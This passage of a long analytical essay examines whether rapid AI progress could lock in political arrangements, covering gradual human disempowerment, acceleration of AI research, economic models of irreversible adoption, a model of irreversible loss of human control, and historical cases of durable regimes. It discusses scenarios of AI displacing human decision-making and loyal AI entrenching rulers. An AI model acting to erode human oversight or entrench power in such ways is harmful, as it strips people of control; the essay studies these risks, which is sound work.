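That is less comforting than it sounds, because the periods in MacAskill's example get longer. If they double from ten years to twenty to forty, the first ten periods cover 10,230 years, and a government with the constant 10 per cent risk per period has a 35 per cent chance of surviving them all. It has roughly a one in six chance of lasting a million years, which for anyone living under it would be practically the same as permanent rule.

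Faster progress could both help and hurt rulers who are trying to make their hold on power more secure in each period than in the last. It would give them more new tools in each year of office. MacAskill points out that an intelligence explosion might put biological weapons within wide reach or produce highly persuasive new ideologies, and rulers could cite either threat to justify widespread surveillance. But any new invention might also let opponents take power. MacAskill expects this source of upheaval to fade once society has invented nearly everything there is to invent. If he is right, fast progress would shorten the turbulent period in which someone could still remove the rulers.

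A hold on power can also grow in scope the longer it lasts, for instance if the world agrees on a few minimal moral norms that slowly lead to many more. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may have already started such a process. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, those values have lasted in recognisable form for over 250 years, and the country may now be the first to build superintelligence and base AI-run institutions on those values. No founder could have planned that. The United States has done neither so far, though, and the values have survived partly because later generations kept changing them.

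### Disempowerment without a plotter

All of this assumes rulers who want to stay in power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how lock-in could happen even if nobody seeks power and every AI system does what its users ask. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held.

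In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. Governments also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with today's oil states, which can give citizens less attention because they don't need their taxes. Harmful ideologies have also been limited until now because they need living followers to spread them, but that limit would no longer apply if AI systems could spread an ideology among themselves.

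Competition then takes people out of decision-making. A company that has a manager check every decision is slower than one that lets AI decide, and may go out of business. A country that keeps humans in charge of its defences fears falling behind one that doesn't. Students also stop training for work they think AI will soon do, which leaves employers with fewer capable people and another reason to use AI.

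Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would shift the problem elsewhere. Citizens who once funded the state would depend on its payments, so the state would gain power over them while they lost their influence over it. In the milder scenario, people could be richer than ever while making fewer of the decisions that matter. Economic statistics would look excellent, and it would be hard to identify the year in which things went wrong. In the harsher scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

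The change is hard to reverse because people lose the leverage they would need to reverse it. Past tyrannies still relied on people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this is why those that failed to meet their people's basic needs eventually collapsed.

"Gradual Disempowerment" presents this as an argument about mechanisms, and it supports the idea of drift in step 2 much better than the role of speed in step 3. The paper says that the process needs no sudden jump in AI capability. A slower world would face the same competitive pressure unless everyone slowed down together. Only some of the paper's mechanisms depend on pace. When AI changes faster, regulators fall further behind, and societies have less time to develop what the paper calls cultural "antibodies", the wariness that people slowly learned to have about spam and online radicalisation.

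In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include the kinds of feedback that worsen disempowerment but omit those that would slow it, such as protest movements, political conflict and changes in how people see the technology. He borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He thinks the path could branch or turn back, and that the expectation of powerful AI might cause upheaval before the AI arrives.

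People do sometimes resist. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that companies cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that these opponents still have votes, jobs and money, and that companies will spend their growing wealth on changing both policy and public opinion. The disagreement is then about whether people will organise before they lose the leverage that makes organising worthwhile. A movement that needs fifteen years to grow may be in time if AI takes thirty years to replace most workers, but too late if it takes five. Jedlička's point is still a reason not to treat the outcome as automatic, but he also lists lock-in among the possible results of the conflict itself, so resistance would not necessarily prevent it.

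### How fast AI is improving

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, and proposed the measure as a basis for shared limits on development. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, at the end of the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026 on, which is 7.1 times as fast.

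The break in the trend doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which adds Anthropic's own loss curve, notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. That stage can make a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. The broader indices also show no break like the one in the loss data. METR's tentative explanation for the gap between loss and capability measures is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet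 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Some of the recent fall in loss may be OpenAI catching up after a delay. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell a long way by GPT-6.2. He also passes on Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this first stage of training, and once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and its unused computing power all at once. If so, the recent rate of decline in loss is a one-off.

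METR's study of Anthropic looked at capability more broadly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research, though it wrote that much of the evidence allowed several interpretations. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may just have got the same benefit from reasoning models that OpenAI got a year earlier, when their introduction brought its 2024 speed-up. These models are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is consistent with that account. In April, it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and linked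 it to reasoning models.

AI progress has clearly accelerated, but the cause is disputed. The cause matters because a new training method gives a single boost, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could give another with every generation.

Either way, the present pace produces gaps that rivals can tolerate, far smaller than the 64-fold gap in the example. If capability used to double every year and now doubles every six months, a company with a six-month lead is 2 times as capable as its rivals instead of 1.4 times. METR also tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. That length has been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so a company six months ahead could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long.

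### The case for slower progress

Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers to test this. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without any outside increase in staff or computing power.

The first number is the return to research, which they put at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, which they estimate at 6.5, measured in ECI points. The second number, the proportional rise in research effort from a model one ECI point better, therefore has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

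Cunningham and colleagues' best available estimate is that each one-point rise in model scores makes staff 9 per cent more productive. It comes from Anthropic's staff, who reported that AI made them four times as productive when the best models scored 16 points higher than those of early 2025. A 9 per cent rise repeated 16 times is about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated. Multiplying 9 per cent by 6.5 gives a little under 0.6, so each gain leads to a further gain a bit more than half as large. The gains therefore shrink towards zero, and together they add up to somewhat over twice the first. METR's finding of a doubled pace is thus compatible with a process that can't sustain itself. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the second number is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown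 100-fold in six months.

Several bottlenecks might keep the number down. New ideas need testing, so a million AI researchers could have to wait for the same chips. High-quality data may also be scarce. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the public training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the result holds for large models, better algorithms alone are less likely to produce an explosion.

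AI may also lack judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was worth choosing.

There are answers to each of these points. Better AI earns money to buy more chips, and AI can help produce training data. Algorithms may need large amounts of computing power mainly because the companies that developed them had plenty of it and little reason to look for algorithms that use less. A system that is good only at narrow optimisation might still discover a method of learning from very few examples, which would then improve its judgement. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration, but outsiders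 can't examine the redacted evidence, and the fact that METR hasn't seen a bottleneck doesn't show that none is near.

Bottlenecks would reduce the danger from runaway leads and give legislatures more time, but they would not remove every danger. If chips are the limit, power goes to whoever owns them, and a chip factory is much harder for a rival to copy than an algorithm. If judgement is the limit, progress will be much faster in software and mathematics than in messier work such as running a government, which is another form of uneven acceleration. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any acceleration.

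### Forecasts of AGI and of lock-in

Forecasts of AI vary with what people are asked to predict. In August 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. In the same month METR published a survey that asked whether the growth rate of the effective computing power behind AI would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave it 8 per cent.

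Expectations were higher in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor unaided. His company is trying to build such systems. METR's *Notes* include a simple model by the researcher Thomas Kwa in which AI does 99 per cent of AI research and development by about 2032. Mowshowitz wrote in November that a naive extrapolation of METR's Anthropic findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Such an extrapolation assumes that none of the bottlenecks matters.

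Forecasts of lock-in are much rarer. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will shrink by about a third this century, which is consistent with quite different situations. There could be a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything about how good the future is, and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing. Or the century could be certain to settle some things and leave most open. In the second case, the standard deviation, or typical spread of outcomes, would shrink by only about 18 per cent, because variance is the square of the standard deviation.

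He makes the estimate for a world in which AGI probably arrives within our lifetimes and sets off explosive technological development. He gives no matching figure for slower development, so the estimate cannot show how much difference speed makes.

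## Economic models of speed and irreversible harm

Economists can model the effects of faster technological progress by varying how quickly a technology improves and holding everything else constant. Several have done this since 2023. Most of them ask how soon society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful and hard to give up.

### A technology that some sectors cannot give up

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, all of which start with an old technology. Each can switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose quality grows faster. The new technology may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster strikes at a random date, and from then on every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality. Returning to the old technology would then be better for these sectors, but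 each has a probability η of being unable to switch back. One of the paper's examples is secondary schools, which might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

Nobody knows whether the disaster is coming. Society starts with some belief μ that it is, and lowers this belief the longer nothing happens. Suppose the belief starts at 20 per cent and a real disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years the belief falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. Society therefore learns by waiting, but goes without the extra output while it waits.

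A planner who wants the greatest total output over time weighs up two amounts for each sector. One is the extra output from using the new technology this year. The other is the chance that disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector stuck, multiplied by everything a stuck sector would lose from then on. If sectors differ only in how much damage they would suffer, the planner should adopt the technology wherever damage is below a threshold L:

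L = α + (ρ − gN) × [(α − e^(−q)) / (μλη) − e^(−q) / (ρ − gO)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| L | Damage below which a sector should adopt, per unit of the new technology's quality | Calculated |
| α | Output from the new technology, per unit of its quality | 1 |
| q | Quality gap: the logarithm of new quality divided by old, so that e^(−q) is old quality as a share of new | e^(−q) = 0.5 |
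| μ | Current belief that a disaster is coming | 0.2 |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if it is coming | 0.1 |
| η | Probability that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back | 0.5 |
| ρ | Rate at which society discounts the future | 5% a year |
| gO | Growth in the old technology's quality | 2% a year |
| gN | Growth in the new technology's quality | 3% or 4% a year |

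### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

With these illustrative values, μλη is 0.01, a 1 per cent chance each year that a sector using the technology gets stuck in a disaster. The first term in the square brackets is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 and the second is 0.5 / 0.03 = 16.7, so the difference is 33.3. If the new technology grows by 3 per cent a year, the multiplier in front is 0.02 and L is 1.67. If it grows by 4 per cent, the multiplier is 0.01 and L is 1.33. If damages are spread evenly across sectors from 1 to 3, about 33 per cent of sectors should adopt the technology when it grows by 3 per cent a year, but only 17 per cent should when it grows by 4 per cent.

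A single sector with damage of 1.5 shows why. In units of the new technology's current output, the sector gains 0.5 a year by adopting. If it gets stuck, it loses the old technology, which has a present value of 16.7, and suffers damage that exceeds its output by 0.5 a year. This net damage grows as the technology improves. At 3 per cent growth, its present value is 0.5 / 0.02 = 25, so the total loss is 41.7. A 1 per cent yearly chance of that loss gives an expected loss of 0.42 a year, which is less than the gain, so the sector should adopt. At 4 per cent growth, the present value of the net damage is 50 and the expected loss rises to 0.67 a year, which is more than the gain, so the sector should wait.

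Faster growth also reduces the share of value lost by delaying adoption. When the growth rate of benefits (gN) is just below society's discount rate (ρ), most of the benefits' value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. As gN approaches ρ, optimal adoption falls to zero.

The comparison so far is at a single moment, with the quality gap and the belief in disaster fixed. Over time, a faster-growing technology also pulls further ahead of the old one, which is a reason to adopt it. The case for adopting it more slowly eventually outweighs this, but that can take a while. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in the working-paper version of the article, give an example in which damages run from one to five times output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Applying the formula year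 by year to their numbers shows that adoption of the faster technology should start around year 9, and of the slower one around year 18. The slower one should be more widely used from around year 22. By year 40, 78 per cent of sectors should be using the slower technology, against 30 per cent for the faster one.

The result holds only if damages are large and grow with the technology. Faster growth makes adoption more attractive if the damage is a fixed sum, or if a stuck sector still produces more than the damage it suffers. Some harms from AI grow with the technology, while others are roughly fixed. Better surveillance makes a police state worse, but retraining a thousand clerks costs about the same however good the software that replaced them is.

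The model also requires gN to stay below ρ, since otherwise the value of the future is infinite and the planner can't compare policies. This condition excludes an intelligence explosion. The example uses the growth rates of an ordinary economy plus a few percentage points from automation, so the model can't show how a planner should respond to a century of progress in ten years. Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and ask readers to treat its conclusions with caution.

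Private companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. In a sector where the damage would be 2 and the company would bear 1.5 of it, society's expected loss at 3 per cent growth is 0.67 a year, more than the gain of 0.5. The company's own expected loss is only 0.42, so it adopts the technology. A tax of 0.25 a year would deter it, but to set such taxes the government would have to know the damages in every sector. If it doesn't, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest temporarily banning the technology in the sectors where it could do most harm.

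This part of the model most resembles de facto lock-in. Thousands of companies each make a sensible decision about their own costs, and together those decisions create arrangements that society cannot undo. The model measures only output and damage, so it does not show how far those arrangements would narrow the long-run future.

### Learning from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a year with no sign of harm is equally strong evidence that the new technology is safe whether every sector uses it or none does. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning". In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he instead examines what happens if people can discover harms only by using AI. In his two-period model, wider use of AI in the first period makes people more likely to find out before the second whether it is harmful.

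Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but does damage of 2 if it is harmful, and the planner values the second period at 90 per cent of the first. A planner who thinks harm is 60 per cent likely expects to lose 0.2 by adopting AI everywhere in the first period. But the planner also has a 40 per cent chance of discovering that AI is safe and gaining 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.36 today. If adoption can be reversed, the experiment is worth 0.16 and the planner should go ahead. Without the chance to learn, a planner should adopt only if harm is less than 50 per cent likely. Learning from use raises that limit to about 66 per cent.

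If adoption can't be reversed, being able to learn about the risk makes optimists more cautious and mild pessimists bolder. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 40 per cent would adopt AI everywhere if there were nothing to learn, but should start with about 78 per cent of full adoption if there is. A planner who puts it at 52 per cent would reject AI altogether if there were nothing to learn, but should start with about 46 per cent if there is. A planner who puts it above roughly 55 per cent should not start adopting AI.

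Gans's assumption looks more realistic for the harms that matter here. He points out that a laboratory can identify the direct effects of AI but not how people and institutions will change in response to it. No test before release could establish whether officials could still overrule AI advice after relying on it for ten years.

But his model also depends on the warning coming while part of the economy is still free to stay out. Entrenchment may give no such warning. A government that uses AI to silence its critics removes the people who would have reported the harm, and if the first country to try it gains control of the others, nobody is left to apply the lesson. In that case, early use exposes people to the danger without teaching them anything useful.

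Gans also describes how options can disappear during research. If the leading type of AI turns out to be harmful, a safer type may by then be too far behind for anyone to switch to. Similarly, military needs influenced the choice of nuclear reactor designs at the expense of safety and efficiency. He recommends funding several approaches to AI at once, including those the market neglects.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

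A regulator may not know whether a technology's harms will show up through use or just with time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both possibilities. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. Scaling up provides some evidence about whether the technology is dangerous ("learning by doing") but risks irreversible harm. Waiting also provides some evidence ("learning by waiting") but delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator. It is also more eager to expand, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm than society does.

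Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a maximum scale for each period that the regulator revises as it learns. Below the maximum, the company can do as it likes and pays no tax. They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result, however the company learns and however eager it is to expand, within the range their model allows.

The regulator sets the limit at the speed it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows. In the worst case, the company knows nothing more and expands up to the limit, so society gets the same outcome as under the regulator's own plan. The company can depart from that plan only by going slower. Since it gains more from expansion than society does, it will slow down only if it has learned something worrying or thinks it might soon. Any caution that is worthwhile for the company in those circumstances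 is also worthwhile for society.

A tax can't offer the same guarantee unless the regulator knows a good deal about the company's motives. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among policies with the best worst case, only the speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway through. This is useful because a company that expects a rule to be dropped has little reason to plan around it.

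In an extension of the model, a dangerous technology can become safe over time as people write laws or invent safeguards, though this happens more slowly the further the technology has already scaled. A speed limit then gives people time to develop remedies as well as to learn. This is close to the weak claim that speed is dangerous because technology advances faster than safeguards.

"Scale" in this model can mean development as well as deployment, so a regulator could apply the limit to AI capability. But the guarantee is only as good as the regulator's own plan. If scaling up is the only way to discover the danger, the regulator also has to risk irreversible harm to learn anything. The model has one company, which obeys the limit, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. They also don't think the limit should always be tight. In hindsight, they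 consider the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems premature, because more powerful systems have since done no significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them.

### Small trials before large commitments

Trying a technology on a small scale is another way to learn without committing everyone. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study developers who are more optimistic about their products than the public is. Taxes work badly in this setting because the regulator can't see what a developer believes, and so can't tell how large a tax would change its decision. A two-stage rule works better. The regulator either permits a full release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, and after the trial it decides whether to allow wider use or withdraw the system. When Guerreiro, Rebelo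 and Teles first presented the idea, people often found it implausible that companies would hold back a release to learn about its risks. The three researchers now point to Anthropic, which gave only restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

A company buying AI faces a similar choice. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, compares full deployment with waiting and with a pilot, which earns nothing at first but teaches staff how to use AI. The comparison depends on how much of AI's later improvement an early system can absorb without being rebuilt. In one example, where it can absorb only a fifth, a pilot is worth 0.12, waiting is worth 0.01 and full deployment loses 0.10. If the company expects AI to improve more, the pilot's value rises to 0.73, while full deployment is worth just 0.02. Faster progress in this case makes learning about AI more valuable relative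 to committing to today's version. But if an early system can absorb most later improvements, full deployment can be the best choice even when progress is fast. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and the model considers only the buyer's profit, leaving out harm to anyone else.

Both models support the idea behind separation, that people can learn from a technology before they commit to it. Both also assume that a trial stays small enough to stop. Guerreiro and colleagues find trials valuable when deployment is reversible, and Tewari's company can always drop its pilot. The firm that tried a free accounting program for a single project also began with a pilot, but it ended up with software it would never replace. A trial protects a choice only if somebody has to approve the next step and refusing is still practical.

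### When people cannot adjust fast enough

Speed can also do lasting harm even when total adoption ends up the same. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models an economy in which AI eventually replaces 35 per cent of human work. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of that total takes 14.6 years on a slow path and 4.4 on a fast one. At the peak, AI displaces 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year on the slow path and almost 9 per cent on the fast one.

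Displaced workers need retraining, but teachers and training places are limited. In the main scenario, the training system can retrain at most 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year. As the queue grows, people wait longer for a new job, and some leave the labour force for good. The share of displaced workers who leave is 8 per cent on the slow path and 26 per cent on the fast path, where it equals about 8 per cent of the whole workforce.

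The fast path delivers the gains from AI sooner, and it is still the better choice if those gains are large enough. In the main scenario, the fast path breaks even if AI makes labour 7.2 per cent more productive by the end of the transition, counting the value of free time to people who no longer work. If only output is counted, the threshold is 12 per cent. Levy Yeyati derives two estimates of the gain from OECD work, 4.1 and 9.4 per cent, so if free time is counted, whether the fast path is worthwhile depends on which estimate is right.

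Doubling the retraining system's capacity beforehand lowers the gain needed to break even on the welfare measure from 7.2 to 3.4 per cent. But companies have little reason to pay for that capacity. In the main scenario, displacing one more worker at the peak of the slow path costs the other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, and the company responsible pays none of it.

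The model's main weakness is that nobody has measured an economy's retraining capacity. Levy Yeyati assumes it and reports results for a range of values. The harm also isn't lock-in, because it is lasting only for the affected workers, and the next generation can train for different jobs. The model does show how speed alone can change a permanent outcome when a necessary response has limited capacity. It doesn't cover courts or legislatures, but they might face a similar queue if AI raised new questions faster than they could settle them.

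### If capability itself takes away the way back

Acemoglu and Lensman's model builds in separation by assuming that the new technology improves at the rate gN whether or not anyone uses it, and that a disaster can permanently harm only the sectors that adopted it. In the model, a planner could keep AI out of every sector for 40 years while it improved, without risking anything in that time, and then adopt it. The result therefore shows how a society should use separation if it is available, but it is not evidence that separation is available.

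One way to relax the assumption is to let η rise as AI improves, so that better AI is harder to give up. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) gives one reason this might happen. It proves that once an AI system costs less than a person, allowing for its risks, a cost-minimising organisation will never switch back. The proof assumes that the human's costs stay fixed and that switching is practically free. Only the higher cost of human workers keeps the organisation from returning to them, so training people better or regulating AI more strictly could reverse the decision.

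*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose skills when they rely on AI. In the model, people learn more slowly the less skill they have left, so a society that has handed a task over completely to AI recovers the skill far more slowly than it lost it. Regular practice greatly reduces the problem. In one setting, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserves 92 per cent more human capability than having no such requirement.

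A higher η makes Acemoglu and Lensman's planner more cautious but doesn't end separation. The planner can still hold off on adoption and wait for disaster to seem less likely. In the worked example with 3 per cent growth, raising η from 0.5 to 1 cuts optimal adoption from 33 to 8 per cent of sectors. In their own example with 2.6 per cent growth, the same change delays full adoption from about year 43 to year 53.

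Staying out gives much less protection if AI can also harm sectors that never adopted it. A parliament might refuse to use AI and still lose its power to a general with an AI-run army. Acemoglu and Lensman don't consider this case, but their model can easily include it. Let φ be the probability that a disaster leaves a sector stuck with the new technology and its damage even though the sector never chose it. The adoption decision then depends on η − φ, the extra risk from adopting, instead of on η.

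Adding this danger makes the planner adopt more. If φ is 0.25 in the worked example, optimal adoption at 3 per cent growth rises from 33 to 83 per cent of sectors. AI is more dangerous in this case, but refusing it prevents only half of the harm, so there is less reason to forgo its benefits. If φ were as high as η, every sector should adopt. A government following this advice would look reckless, but adoption would be its best option because it could no longer control the danger by limiting adoption.

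Faster growth then does damage that no decision about adoption can prevent. For a sector with damage of 2, the unavoidable part of the expected loss is 0.33 a year when the technology grows by 3 per cent and 0.58 when it grows by 4 per cent. The higher loss exceeds the 0.5 that the sector could gain by using the technology. At that rate, the planner would want to slow the technology itself, but the model doesn't allow this.

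The strong claim amounts to saying that φ is high and nothing can lower it. Under the weak claim, safeguards, including those against coups, can lower it. None of these economic models estimates φ, which depends more on how power works than on the costs of adoption.

The economist Li Gan's model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) comes closer to this situation, because the danger in it rises with AI capability. Gan considers an irreversible loss of human control over AI and, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separates two sources of risk. "State hazard" builds up every month that an AI model of a given capability exists and operates. "Step hazard" comes from advancing to a more capable model, and depends on how far capability rises, not how quickly.

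Slowing down can therefore raise the chance of catastrophe if nothing else changes. Suppose an advance carries a total step hazard of 0.5, and state hazard is 0.03 a month. Over 18 months the hazards add up to 1.04, which means a 65 per cent chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−1.04)). If the same advance takes 36 months, the step hazard is unchanged but the total state hazard doubles, and the chance rises to 79 per cent. If safety research halved both hazards throughout the 36 months, the chance would be 55 per cent.

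In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent at full speed. It falls to 8 per cent if a company first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then develops AI along the original path while continuing that research with the remaining computing power. The scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. If the reduction is very small, the extra months mainly prolong the danger.

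## What history shows about fast change and lasting arrangements

History gives strong reason to doubt that fast AI progress would lock anything in, because new technology has usually made trouble for people in power. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the printing press significantly helped spread Protestantism, and Jedlička thinks it also contributed to Europe's later religious conflicts, including the Thirty Years' War. Much earlier, farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy over more equal ways of living. If AI packed a century of such inventions into ten years, that decade might also bring a century's worth of fallen governments and discarded values, which would open up new options.

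The political effects of a new technology depend heavily on who gets it. Dissenters could afford printing presses, but the Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, faced employers who owned the machines and a government that sent troops to protect them. Jedlička cites the Luddites, and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, as evidence that disruptive technology provokes revolt, but accepts that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. Political upheaval can also come long after an invention. Luther's protest against the Church in 1517 came more than 60 years after Gutenberg's first printed books.

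### Why past regimes fell

Finnveden and colleagues respond to the objection by asking what brought down past governments and whether those causes would still operate once AGI exists. They discuss foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological and social change, and internal rebellion, and say the list may be incomplete.

Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec Empire after about a century. Prosperity abroad can also weaken a regime. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. AI would remove these foreign threats only if one power dominated the world, states formed a world government, or defence became much easier than attack. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a world government has not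 been technically feasible for long, so its absence so far is weak evidence that none will arise. But there is little sign of one forming, and the number of United Nations member states has grown from 51 in 1945 to 193 today. As long as several powers have advanced AI, each has to fear the others, and the foreign threat to each regime could even grow.

Death has kept some rulers from making their values last. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to their old gods and demolished many of the monuments. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Anders Sandberg estimates that dictators who didn't age would not rule much longer, which is compatible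 with Caplan's view because the estimate concerns time in office, not what regimes believe. Stalin's party stayed in power for 38 years after his death, but his successors soon ended the mass terror. If AI systems governed, succession would almost certainly cause less ideological change, because people can copy and store the systems. It is less certain that human rulers will live much longer.

New technology would stop destabilizing governments once society had made every important invention, a condition called technological maturity. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant coalition could be safe well before then. In the past, inventions changed values mainly by helping some groups outgrow or outfight others of similar strength, and a coalition with any number of loyal AI systems would have no rivals of similar strength. Even so, a new technology might lead people to want a different government.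 A coalition that wanted to keep power, obey its people and leave their beliefs alone would then have to give up one of these aims. A ruler who cared only about power would not have this problem, so the most ruthless regimes would be the most secure. Until some coalition becomes dominant, however, rapid invention makes new technology a stronger source of instability.

Internal rebellions succeed either because a regime's own soldiers and officials join in or stand aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to defeat them. Loyal AI would prevent the first kind, and a large enough advantage in force would prevent the second. Regimes have also had to give their human supporters reasons to obey, such as the belief that God chose the king. An AI system that shared the regime's goal would need no such belief. Of the four causes, internal rebellion is the one AI could change most, but only if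 people can make AI reliably loyal.

### A constitution that lasted and a faith that did not

MacAskill uses the US Constitution as an example of a settlement whose values might outlast the arrival of AGI. It has been in force since 1789, through the introduction of railways, broadcasting and nuclear weapons, so technological change does not always end political arrangements. Americans have amended it 27 times, though the amendment abolishing slavery came only after a civil war.

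The US Constitution's guarantee of equal votes in the Senate is much harder to change than its other provisions, because no state can lose its equal vote without its own consent. In 1790 Virginia, the most populous state, had about 13 times as many people as Delaware, the least populous. California now has nearly 70 times as many people as Wyoming, and each still elects two senators. The framers chose equal votes for thirteen states, but the disparity grew without any further decision, and any state that benefits from it can refuse to give it up. This makes equal representation in the Senate one of the closest historical parallels to de facto lock-in.

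The framers of the U.S. Constitution ignored an entrenched rule. The earlier Articles of Confederation declared the union of the states "perpetual" and required every state to agree to any amendment. The framers decided that nine of the thirteen states would be enough to adopt their new constitution, and the Articles lasted only eight years. The unanimity rule didn't stop them because the people who would have had to enforce it went along with the change, which an AI system built to enforce the Articles might not have done.

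It is also hard to know how much the US Constitution helped its founders' values survive. Canada and New Zealand have broadly similar liberal values and very different constitutions. If those values would have flourished in America anyway, their survival there is not an example of path-dependence, however long they last.

Force has sometimes removed a set of values permanently. In 1209 Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. By MacAskill's account, it killed about 200,000 of them over twenty years, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Innocent died in 1216, so others had to continue the campaign, and inquisitors hunted Cathars long after the fighting ended. But the Church did not secure lasting control of the region's beliefs. In the sixteenth century, towns such as Nîmes and Montauban became Protestant strongholds.

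The Albigensian Crusade left nobody to teach Catharism, so the Church did not have to destroy it again. Keeping southern France Catholic would have required the Church to succeed in every generation. It may therefore be easier to destroy an option than to lock one in. This matters for AI because a brief period of great power might be enough to eliminate some values permanently.

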